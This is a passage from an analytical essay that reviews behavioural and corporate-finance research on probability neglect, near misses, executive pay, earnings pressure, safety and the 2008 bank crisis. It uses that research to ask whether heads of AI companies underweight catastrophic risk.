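Average choices can hide large differences between people. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked participants to bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents and some people bid nothing while others bid much more. The researchers found the same split in a second experiment with a 1% chance of losing $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

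The split also persists with larger sums. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) ran an insurance experiment with high stakes and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. How worried people were mattered much more to their offers than how likely they thought the loss was. Making a vague probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what they would pay.

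Strong emotion seems to worsen probability neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how likely an outcome is. In an experiment Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplied the payment to avoid losing money by 18, but the payment to avoid a shock by less than 1.5.

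Pleasant feelings can have the same effect. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Business of Managing Decisions*, Rottenstreich says an executive emotionally attached to a new product may treat every probability of success alike, and be far too aggressive or far too timid when success is unlikely. An executive who dreams of curing diseases with AI could therefore be as insensitive to the odds of those benefits as other people are to the odds of disaster.

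The people who pay nothing, like those in the experiments Sunstein cites, may be ignoring any probability below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), a set of laboratory studies, offers this as one explanation for why participants bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that this can be rational, because finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort. A homeowner who expects it to be tiny may sensibly not bother to find out. The head of a frontier developer has a much weaker excuse, because the stakes are enormous and the company can afford to investigate, although investigation may not settle the probability.

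Whether a risk falls below someone's threshold can depend on how its probability is presented. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, discuss a company considering earthquake protection for a plant that will operate for 25 years. Managers are much more likely to take the danger seriously if told that the chance of an earthquake is one in five over the plant's lifetime than if told it is one in 100 each year, though the two figures describe nearly the same risk. Similarly, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over twenty years might alarm an executive who would ignore a chance of half a percent a year. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, call it an open question whether the effect of the longer-term figure lasts.

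### How managers talk about risk

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), the organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira compared how executives think about risk with what decision theory recommends. They concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Managers tended to think of a risk as the amount they could lose, and they disregarded very unlikely outcomes, however serious.

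These two habits have opposite effects when the danger is extinction. Extinction is the greatest risk of all when judged by the size of the loss, but a manager who considers it too improbable to think about will never weigh that loss. Small differences in how plausible the danger seems could therefore produce large differences in behaviour, much as in the insurance experiments.

March and Shapira found that performance targets also direct managers' attention. An executive focused on a launch date or a rival's sales may not think about a remote danger. Managers also distinguished sharply between gambling, where they would have to accept the odds, and taking risks, where they expected to improve the odds by skill. This could help explain how the head of an AI company might accept an alarming estimate for the industry and still feel comfortable about their own projects.

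Shapira later surveyed 700 managers. According to the publisher's account of Shapira's *Risk Taking*, executives imagine possible scenarios rather than estimate probabilities. The wish to avoid particularly dangerous results also strongly influences them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers routinely ignore disasters. They may ignore only the disasters they don't imagine.

Experiments on managerial decisions suggest a similar lack of interest in probabilities. Kunreuther and colleagues describe one in which only 22% of participants asked for the probabilities when evaluating several risky business choices. Another group received precise probabilities, but fewer than 20% of them used the word "probability" when thinking aloud. People might sometimes have good reason to disregard such figures, since a business forecast can be little better than a guess, but they can't judge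 whether the figures are good enough to use if they never ask for them.

Companies may weigh rare disasters better than the individuals who work for them. The blog post *To increase efforts to dealt with catastrophic risks, shift responsibility from individuals* quotes a study of how firms buy insurance. When the price rises by 10%, firms cut their terrorism cover by 2.4% and their ordinary property cover by 2.9%, so they are at least as committed to insuring against the rare disaster as against everyday damage. Most homeowners don't voluntarily buy catastrophe cover. Firms have insurance specialists, and insurers' prices give them a yearly measure of the danger, but there is no such price for human extinction.

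### Lucky escapes

A near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't, can be a warning or a false reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one whose mission failed.

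In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses before asking them to make a risky choice. These participants chose the riskier option more often than those who were not told, because they felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

A lucky escape can justify a little reassurance. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a sticking valve causes an explosion 1% of the time or 10% of the time, so their overall estimate is 5.5%. If the valve sticks three times without an explosion, they should lower that estimate to about 4.9%. But if they had expected the valve never to stick, they have also discovered a new way for the plant to explode, so their estimate of the plant's overall danger should go up.

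Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk after a near miss they see as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. Both interpretations can fit the same incident, because safeguards may have held even though one more mistake would have led to disaster.

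Expertise does not seem to protect against false reassurance. In studies of floods and hurricanes reported by Newswise, professional risk experts took fewer precautions after a near miss, as did members of the public. Tinsley has since argued that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them because of basic psychology as well as poor leadership.

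### Where this leaves the head of an AI company

AI executives have read estimates of the odds of catastrophe. A 10% chance of extinction is no smaller than the chance of losing 32 points in the Technion experiment, where most students who read the odds accepted a sure loss to avoid the gamble. If executives had only the estimates to go on, prospect theory would predict too much caution. But experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, so the estimates are more like the vague probabilities in Schade and colleagues' experiment, where what people would pay depended mainly on how worried they were.

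The executive's own experience has also been reassuring so far, since humanity has survived each release of a stronger model. This is weak evidence of safety, because a clean record is likely whether each release has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. After 20 releases, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe would be 82% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower.

The students could have found the rare outcome by clicking more often, but nobody can learn about extinction that way. The students also drew from the same gamble every time, whereas each new AI model is a different gamble, and safe releases of weak systems reveal little about a much more capable one. In banking, economists call it disaster myopia when a disaster seems less likely the longer it has not happened.

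Smaller incidents come closest to providing a correction. AI systems have misbehaved in ways that caused limited harm, and an executive could treat these episodes either as disasters that almost happened or as proof that the company can cope. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that an executive who took the second view could sincerely keep giving the same estimate in interviews, such as "10%", while feeling safer and taking larger risks.

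It is unclear how common such executives are. The insurance experiments suggest that some people in the same position would worry a great deal. Those people may be less willing to run a company that builds powerful AI, which would leave the less worried in charge. But some founders say they started their companies partly because they feared AI.

None of the participants in these experiments was running a frontier developer, and the stakes were often trivial. The 32-point prize in another of the Technion problems was worth 64 cents. Higher stakes make people search more. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues include, people drew 33 times instead of 11 when payments were ten times larger, but a gap of 13 points between reading and sampling remained. The NASA and hurricane studies are better evidence about professionals, though rating a fictional manager is very different from deciding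 whether to delay a product worth billions.

A chief executive also has months to decide, a staff of analysts and a board to answer to. Advisers might correct a mistake about probabilities or share it, and experiments on people who choose alone can't show which. The gambling and insurance experiments don't test how people treat risks to others either. Participants who underweighted a rare loss were risking their own money, so their choices are evidence of misjudgement rather than indifference to other people.

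## Statistical studies of pay, horizons and risk-taking in ordinary companies

Economists have also studied real executives, using surveys, company accounts and injury records. Very little of this research concerns catastrophes, but it shows how readily executives give up long-term value to make the current quarter's results look better, and whether safety suffers when they do.

### Meeting the quarterly forecast

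Companies listed on the stock market report their earnings every three months, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked financial executives at 401 companies what they would do if earnings looked likely to miss a target. Among the listed companies, 80% would cut discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value.

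Another question described a project that returns 16% at a company whose cost of capital is 12%. The project is worth doing, but it would take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share, which analysts expect to be $1.90.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
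| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but the chance of going ahead drops by 21 percentage points when going ahead would make the company miss the forecast.

Bonuses don't seem to be the main reason companies meet targets. Only 40% of the executives agreed that companies do so to help employees earn bonuses, while 77% mentioned managers' reputations and 82% the share price. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." But executives may prefer not to admit that bonuses influence them, and a higher share price also makes their own shares worth more.

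Executives at unprofitable companies were no more patient. At 71% of these companies, they would delay a project even if the delay sacrificed a little value, compared with 51% of profitable companies and 72% of technology companies.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they may not be typical. They may also act differently from how they say they would, though people seldom exaggerate their willingness to harm their own company. A bigger limitation is that the sacrifices were mostly small. Graham and colleagues report that 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings, but 52% would make only a small sacrifice and 2% a large one. Most of the executives also thought they were choosing correctly, because investors punish a missed forecast so severely. These answers don't show whether they would risk the company's survival.

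### When an executive's shares vest

A chief executive who privately expects bad news has reason both to sell shares and to invest less. So even if companies invest less when their chief executives sell shares, this does not by itself show that pay affects what executives do.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoided this problem by measuring how much of a chief executive's equity vests in each quarter. That amount depends mostly on grants made several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Chief executives tend to sell more when more of their equity vests, since few people want nearly all their wealth in one company. The vesting schedule therefore shortens their horizons in some quarters without changing their beliefs, which is close to the ideal test of whether short horizons matter.

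The researchers used data on US chief executives' pay from 2006 onwards and allowed for lasting differences between companies. In quarters when the amount vesting was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, growth in spending on research and capital equipment was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, or $20 million a year for a company with $10 billion in assets. This reduction is moderate, equal to 11% of the average company's ratio of investment to assets. In quarters with more vesting, companies were also more likely to announce that earnings would be good, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after those announcements.

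Another possible explanation is that boards scheduled the vesting for times when they expected few good investments, but the result held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old. Or the chief executives might have been cutting waste, but the researchers found no other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs. This evidence is indirect, and Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, accepts that it is hard to show that a cut erodes long-term value, even when researchers have shown that pay caused the cut.

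### Public and private companies

If the stock market makes managers impatient, companies that are not listed on it should invest more. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* by comparing similar public and private companies. *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist, reports that the data on private companies covered around 300,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011. Private companies invested nearly 10% of their assets each year and public ones 4%, according to NYU Stern, where two of the researchers worked. Private companies also responded 3.4 times more strongly to changes in investment opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if stock market pressure caused it.

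The main weakness of comparing public and private companies is that companies choose whether to list. A company may go public when its fastest growth is over, and matching it with a private company of similar size doesn't remove that difference. The comparison also depends on Asker and colleagues' stated assumption that private companies with few owners face less short-term pressure. In Graham and colleagues' survey, 86% of executives at private companies said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, slightly more than at public ones. The survey included only 46 private companies, but private ownership evidently doesn't free managers from targets. A private company may have to impress its bank, or the investors it hopes will buy its shares when it lists.

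### The case against general short-termism

Some scholars doubt that short-termism is a serious problem for the economy as a whole. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that critics have made the same complaint since about 1980. If they had been right, profits should have suffered by now, yet American corporate profits were near record highs. Investors also pay high prices for young companies that have never made a profit, which suggests that they care about more than current earnings. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds that several of the most valuable companies on the stock market spend heavily on research.

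These are good reasons to doubt that short-termism is ruining American business. A smaller bias of the kind that Edmans and colleagues measured could still exist, since a company can cut a few projects when shares vest and still do well. The same reasons apply to AI developers, because investors who support a company through years of losses are looking beyond the next quarter.

But high profits are poor evidence about tail risks, because a company that saves money by accepting a small yearly chance of disaster will usually earn higher profits for decades without a disaster happening. And even long-sighted investors have no financial reason to count losses that fall on others.

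### Pressure on safety

Injury records give more direct evidence of whether managers economise on safety. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that only just met analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Only just meeting a forecast is suspicious because managers may have strained to do it.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study by Caskey and Ozel of 868 companies, using more than 35,000 annual injury records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. At companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with one in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury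 rate was 5% to 15% higher at those that met or just beat the forecast.

Injuries were more common where these companies got more output from each worker or cut discretionary spending, which probably includes some safety training and supervision. However, a rush of orders could have produced both the extra injuries and just enough profit to meet the forecast. The study shows a correlation, and the companies that narrowly met their forecasts may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways.

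The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can jeopardise. The data fit two explanations. One is that managers take more care when their company bears more of the cost of injuries. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) favours the other, suggesting that managers attend more to an approaching earnings target than to a remote chance of injury, and that unions and insurance bills make injuries harder to overlook.

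Other researchers have since used Caskey and Ozel's method to study harm to outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review describes one study that found US companies that narrowly met or beat their forecasts released 15% more toxins than companies whose results were too far from the forecast for managers to close the gap. The Review also reports that worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, although the new owners may have just wanted a clean record before selling.

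Attention from the stock market can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies covered by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts' awkward questions may therefore do some good, even if the targets they set do harm. It is less clear whether they could ask useful questions about the safety of an AI system, which is harder to compare across companies than an injury rate.

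### When money is short

Companies may also neglect safety because they can't easily pay for it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by slightly more. Injury rates were no higher before a rise in debt, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt.

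Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating that correlation as strong evidence of cause, so they also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unconnected with safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate for a limited time.
- In 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due suddenly found it hard to borrow.
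- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers, some of which also owned unrelated businesses.

Each event affected some companies and not others, so the researchers could compare changes in injury rates at similar workplaces. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Some hidden difference could explain any one of these comparisons, but it is harder to think of one that would explain all three.

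An executive in this position may be patient, understand the danger and know that a precaution would eventually pay for itself, but still be unable to find the money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were also worth less, so shareholders probably lost out too. By analogy, a well-funded AI developer could be safer than one short of money. But money also pays for faster AI development, which has no close equivalent in a study of factory accidents.

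### Why injuries are an imperfect guide

The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had 353 employees and an injury rate of about 4%, or roughly 15 injuries a year. A manager who cuts the training budget can see the result within months. The head of an AI company who cuts testing may see nothing go wrong for years, and the first clear signal could be the catastrophe itself. By that reasoning, we would expect managers to neglect rare disasters more than injuries.

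The opposite is also possible. A broken wrist on a factory floor doesn't threaten the chief executive's career, let alone their life, and many chief executives probably never hear about it. An explosion that could destroy the company is more likely to reach the board. The precautions also differ, since better handrails don't stop a chemical tank from exploding.

Statistics can't settle this, because disasters are too rare. Suppose each company has a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year. Researchers following 868 companies for ten years would expect to see about nine disasters. If earnings pressure raised the risk by 12% at every company, they would expect only one more, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. Cohn and Wardlaw note that executives have a similar difficulty, because the benefit of preventing infrequent serious accidents is hard to quantify, which makes the spending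 hard to justify to investors.

### Start-ups between funding rounds

Venture capital funds invest in young companies, usually in stages. A start-up may have enough money for a year or two and then have to convince investors to provide more. This could give founders a short horizon even if they intend to keep their shares for decades.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, compared start-ups that received their first venture capital in booms with ones that received it in quieter times. The start-ups funded in booms were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents. Plentiful money seems to let investors back riskier ideas, although booms might also attract different kinds of founders.

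The effect on safety is much less clear. The injury studies cover companies that publish accounts, so they provide little evidence about start-ups. Founders who are running out of money might skip precautions, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest, while those with too much might take on more than the company can manage safely. Separating these effects would require records of safety work at many start-ups before and after each round of funding.

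### Options and extreme results

Because an option can never be worth less than zero, paying executives heavily in options might lead to disasters as well as successes. Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, tested this on 950 listed US companies. They measured how much of each chief executive's pay came as options over three years, how much the company invested in the fourth year, and how it performed in the fifth.

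Where stock options made up at least half of the chief executive's pay, 10.1% of companies produced big losses for shareholders and 6.8% produced big gains, according to Brigham Young University, where Sanders worked. Where options made up a fifth of pay or less, big losses did not outnumber big gains. Big losses and big gains were more evenly balanced under chief executives who owned a lot of shares than under those who had a lot of options.

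The researchers compared each company's performance with what its size, industry and recent results would predict. Even so, boards may grant more options at companies that face unusual uncertainty, so the options could be correlated with the risk without causing it.

Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend dealt with this objection in a paper also called *Swinging for the Fences* (2013). Many companies plan option grants in cycles lasting several years, so the value of a grant can change for reasons unrelated to the company's current prospects. When new options were worth 10% more, the company's share price became 2% to 6% more volatile. This is better evidence that options cause risk-taking, but most of the added risk came from borrowing, which endangers a company's shareholders and lenders but not necessarily the public.

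Options that have already gained a lot of value seem instead to discourage risk-taking. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes a study that separated chief executives' existing gains on their options from their possible future gains. A rise in possible future gains from $18 million to $46 million went with 33% more risk-taking in company strategy, while a similar rise in existing gains went with 18% less. Chief executives with more to lose were apparently more careful. This fits the calculation that an executive with old, valuable options should behave much like a shareholder.

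The largest awards can work differently, because many pay out only if the share price reaches an ambitious target. In 2020 Airbnb promised its chief executive 12 million shares in ten equal batches, the first at a share price of $125 and the last at $485. The last batch would be worth $582 million at that price, but the chief executive would receive none of it if the price stopped just short. This gives an executive a strong reason to gamble when the share price is slightly below a target.

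Larcker, Seru and Tayan (2026), in *Swinging for the Fences*, examined 40 awards to 28 chief executives between 2016 and 2022, from packages worth at least $100 million each. The company's shares beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for only 13 of the awards. Among awards that had ended, the median company's shares had fallen by 27.5%, compared with a median rise of 32.9% in the index. Nobody knows how these companies would have done without the awards. Many were young or struggling, and a board might reasonably accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of enormous success. That reasoning depends on the losses being limited to what shareholders put in.

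### Confident executives and founders

A chief executive can also take too much risk out of sincere optimism. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used stock options to identify such optimism at 394 large US companies. Most chief executives already have too much of their wealth in their own company, so they should usually exercise valuable options well before expiry. Malmendier and Tate classified those who kept holding them as overconfident. These executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company, and investors reacted worse to the purchases they announced. Good inside information doesn't seem to explain why they held on, because on average they didn't profit from waiting.

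Another form of overconfidence, making forecasts with too narrow a range, bears more directly on rare events. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked finance chiefs for a range that would contain the stock market's return with 80% probability. Over ten years and more than 13,000 forecasts, the actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The forecasts all concerned a single decade, which included the crash of 2008, so the exact figure could be misleading. But an executive whose ranges are this narrow will expect too few extreme outcomes of any kind, including disasters.

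Overconfidence has benefits too. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found that companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices but also won more patents, at least in innovative industries. A board that wants breakthroughs might deliberately choose an overconfident chief executive.

Founders appear more optimistic than professional managers. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen found that founders who ran large American companies used more positive language in public and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high. But founders don't seem especially impatient. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reported in 2009 that companies run by their founders invested more in research, and that their shares beat comparable investments by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002, or 4.4% after allowing for other differences. Founders of failing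 companies often lose their jobs, so those who remain look better than founders in general. Still, if the founder of an AI company underweights a catastrophe, these studies make excessive optimism a more likely reason than a wish to cash in quickly.

### Chief executives who lived through disasters

Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, found that the severity of a disaster affects whether people who have seen it take the next one more seriously. They identified the birth counties of 1,508 American-born chief executives and counted deaths there from earthquakes, floods, storms and similar events when the executives were between five and fifteen.

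Chief executives from counties with a moderate number of disaster deaths, relative to population, ran companies with leverage ratios (debt compared with assets) 3.4% higher than at companies run by people from counties with no disaster deaths. Their companies also held less cash, bought other companies more often and were more likely to go bankrupt. Chief executives from the worst-hit counties were more cautious than either group, and their companies' leverage ratios were 3.7% lower than those of the group from counties with no disaster deaths.

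The researchers inferred these childhood experiences from birthplaces, so they can't know what any particular child saw or whether the family had moved away. When they assigned birthplaces at random as a check, the pattern disappeared. It is still unclear whether the disasters changed people's attitudes in general or only those of the few who later ran large companies. The researchers say in *What Doesn’t Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that they did not explore how people overcome a disaster and go on to become chief executives.

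The results resemble those of the near-miss experiments, in which people who had escaped harm often felt safer and took more risk. Handling several minor AI incidents may affect an executive in the same way as living through a moderate flood in childhood, making them more willing to take risks.

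## Bank executives before the 2008 crisis

Disasters are usually too rare for statistics to show what makes executives careless about them. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 is an exception because it hit almost every American bank at once, and the larger listed banks had already disclosed what their chief executives owned. It is the best-documented test of whether a large personal stake stops people from taking ruinous risks.

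House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. During the boom, lenders gave mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them. Banks bundled these loans into securities, sold some and kept others, and lost heavily when house prices fell.

### What the chief executives had to lose

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 banks with complete data on the chief executive's pay and holdings at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held shares and options worth 8.1 times their total pay for that year. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers $912 million. The median chief executive owned shares worth more than 25 times their base salary, while companies that require chief executives to own shares typically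 ask for three to five times.

Banks whose chief executives had more to lose tended to do worse in the crisis, the opposite of what would be expected if a stake makes people careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each executive's stake as the number of dollars the executive would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. They then compared the banks' results, allowing for differences such as size. A stake larger by one standard deviation was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008, and a return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) 10.5 points lower. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the median executive, who would gain $500,000 from a 1% rise, and one who would gain $2.3 million.

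The result held when the researchers left out investment banks such as Lehman. It mostly lost statistical significance when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares, so the evidence that large stakes didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Cash bonuses and options didn't explain which banks did worst, which is evidence against blaming the crisis on options' limited downside.

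An executive who saw the crash coming could have sold in time, but more than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales in 2007 or 2008. As a group, they sold about 2% of their shares in a typical quarter, and new awards roughly replaced the shares they sold. Sales jumped only in the quarter when Lehman failed, which was too late. Executives must report any deal that protects them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none. Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

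These losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that bankers knowingly sacrificed their banks' survival for a few good years, because anyone with that plan would have wanted to sell their shares before the collapse. They are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that owning a large stake ensures caution, since Cayne and Fuld each had around a billion dollars invested in their firms and both firms collapsed.

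The larger stakes may not have caused the larger losses. A confident executive might keep more shares and also approve riskier lending. Many of the bank chiefs held valuable options that they were free to exercise, behaviour that Malmendier and Tate used to identify overconfidence.

### Money already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that looking only at the losses of 2008 leaves out the years before them. They added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman had received since 2000, excluding salaries.

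| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

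Shareholders who kept their shares throughout those years lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains. Neither firm took back any bonuses when the profits they were based on disappeared.

Both firms generally made executives wait five years before they could sell the shares they were awarded. A wait of this length restrains a new executive far more than one who has served for ten years, because the long-serving executive has older awards that become available to sell each year. Most executives at the two firms had been there for many years, and both teams took money out in every year of the period.

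Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* gives a numerical example of how regularly selling shares could make a bad strategy attractive to executives. Each year the strategy has a five-in-six chance of earning $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion, for an average loss of $417 million. Investors wrongly believe that the possible loss is only $1 billion, which would make the strategy gain $250 million a year on average, so they bid up the shares. The chance of going three years without the big loss is 58%, and an executive who sells shares during those years can make a fortune from a strategy they know to be ruinous.

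Bhagat and Bolton studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions. Between 2000 and 2008, the institutions' chief executives bought shares in their own companies 73 times and sold 2,048 times. They took out $1.8 billion from trading, after subtracting what they paid to buy shares and exercise options, and received another $900 million in salaries and bonuses. In 2008 they lost $2 billion on the shares they still held, which left them $649 million ahead.

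### One executive, two answers

Two methods of measuring Fuld's gains and losses give opposite results. By Bebchuk and colleagues' method, he gained $222 million, because he received $523 million in bonuses and share sales after starting with holdings worth $301 million. By Bhagat and Bolton's method, he ended up $311 million worse off, because he received $485 million and then lost $796 million in 2008. The results differ mainly because the first method subtracts the value of his holdings in 2000, while the second subtracts his losses in 2008, including the wealth he had built up on paper by the start of that year.

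The starting date matters as much. The chief executives Bhagat and Bolton studied were together $649 million ahead counting from 2000, but $412 million behind counting from 2004.

The right calculation depends on when the executives made the decisions that led to their banks' collapse. Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 because the firms moved into mortgage securities well before the collapse. If an executive in 2002 expected to sell a fifth of their remaining shares every year, then, ignoring new awards, a collapse five years later would threaten only about a third of the shares they held in 2002. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, when money the executives had already taken out was safe whatever the bank did next. They still had a great deal to lose then, and they kept both their shares and their banks' exposure to housing.

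An honest executive who sold some shares every year to diversify and was then surprised by the crash would also have come out ahead over the nine years, so coming out ahead isn't evidence of bad faith. In a second test, Bhagat and Bolton compared their 14 institutions with 37 banks that took no money from the government's rescue programme. Relative to holdings in 2000, the median chief executive sold 60% at the 14 institutions and 4% at the other banks. But several of the 14, including Lehman and the insurer AIG, are in the group because of their part in the crisis. Very large banks may also award more shares, which gives their executives more to sell.

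Both sides accept that the executives did not expect an imminent collapse. Bebchuk and colleagues add that they have shown an incentive to take excessive risks, not that anyone acted on it. But an executive who expects no imminent collapse can still know that the bank is running a serious risk. Suppose Fuld had believed that Lehman had a 5% chance of failing each year and that its shares would otherwise rise by 15% a year. Keeping the shares would still have offered an expected return of about 9% a year. The failure to sell is therefore strong evidence that bank chiefs did not know a crash was coming, but much weaker evidence that they saw no danger.

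### Buying houses at the top of the market

Cheng and colleagues studied home purchases, which avoid some of these difficulties because employers don't pay bonuses in houses. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities, and looked up their homes in public property records. They compared the managers with 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding.

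In 2005, near the peak of the housing market, the securitisation managers bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The difference between the managers and the lawyers could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in southern California than in New York, where prices rose and fell much less. Over the whole decade, the managers did worse by buying and selling homes than they would have by keeping the ones they owned in 2000, and they lost more this way than the analysts did.

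Managers at the firms that issued mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that bought the securities, even though the sellers should have been the most likely to know that the securities were bad. Managers at the companies whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their homes than those at the companies whose shares held up best.

Large bonuses may have tempted some managers to buy homes they would enjoy whatever happened to prices. But the analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose, though by less. When the bust came, the managers also quickly sold the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last. They could have been betting against housing in ways that property records don't show, although that was difficult at the time.

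Some people in the industry clearly knew that something was wrong. The official inquiry into the crisis reported that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which bankers called their own products garbage. This doesn't contradict the evidence from home purchases, because a trader could know that one bundle of mortgages was worthless and still believe that house prices would hold up across the country. Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the AIG unit that dealt in mortgage securities, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on them, but AIG later needed one of the largest government rescues.

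### Disaster myopia

Bankers had made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when the big international banks lent heavily to developing countries. Several of those countries could not keep up their payments after 1982. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) attributes the lending to the banks' tendency to underestimate the probability of rare shocks.

They trace the tendency to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster seems less likely as memories of the last one fade. People also tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as in the insurance experiments. Together, these shortcuts make the danger seem smaller each year until people ignore it altogether. Meanwhile the bank lends more and keeps less in reserve, which makes it more fragile.

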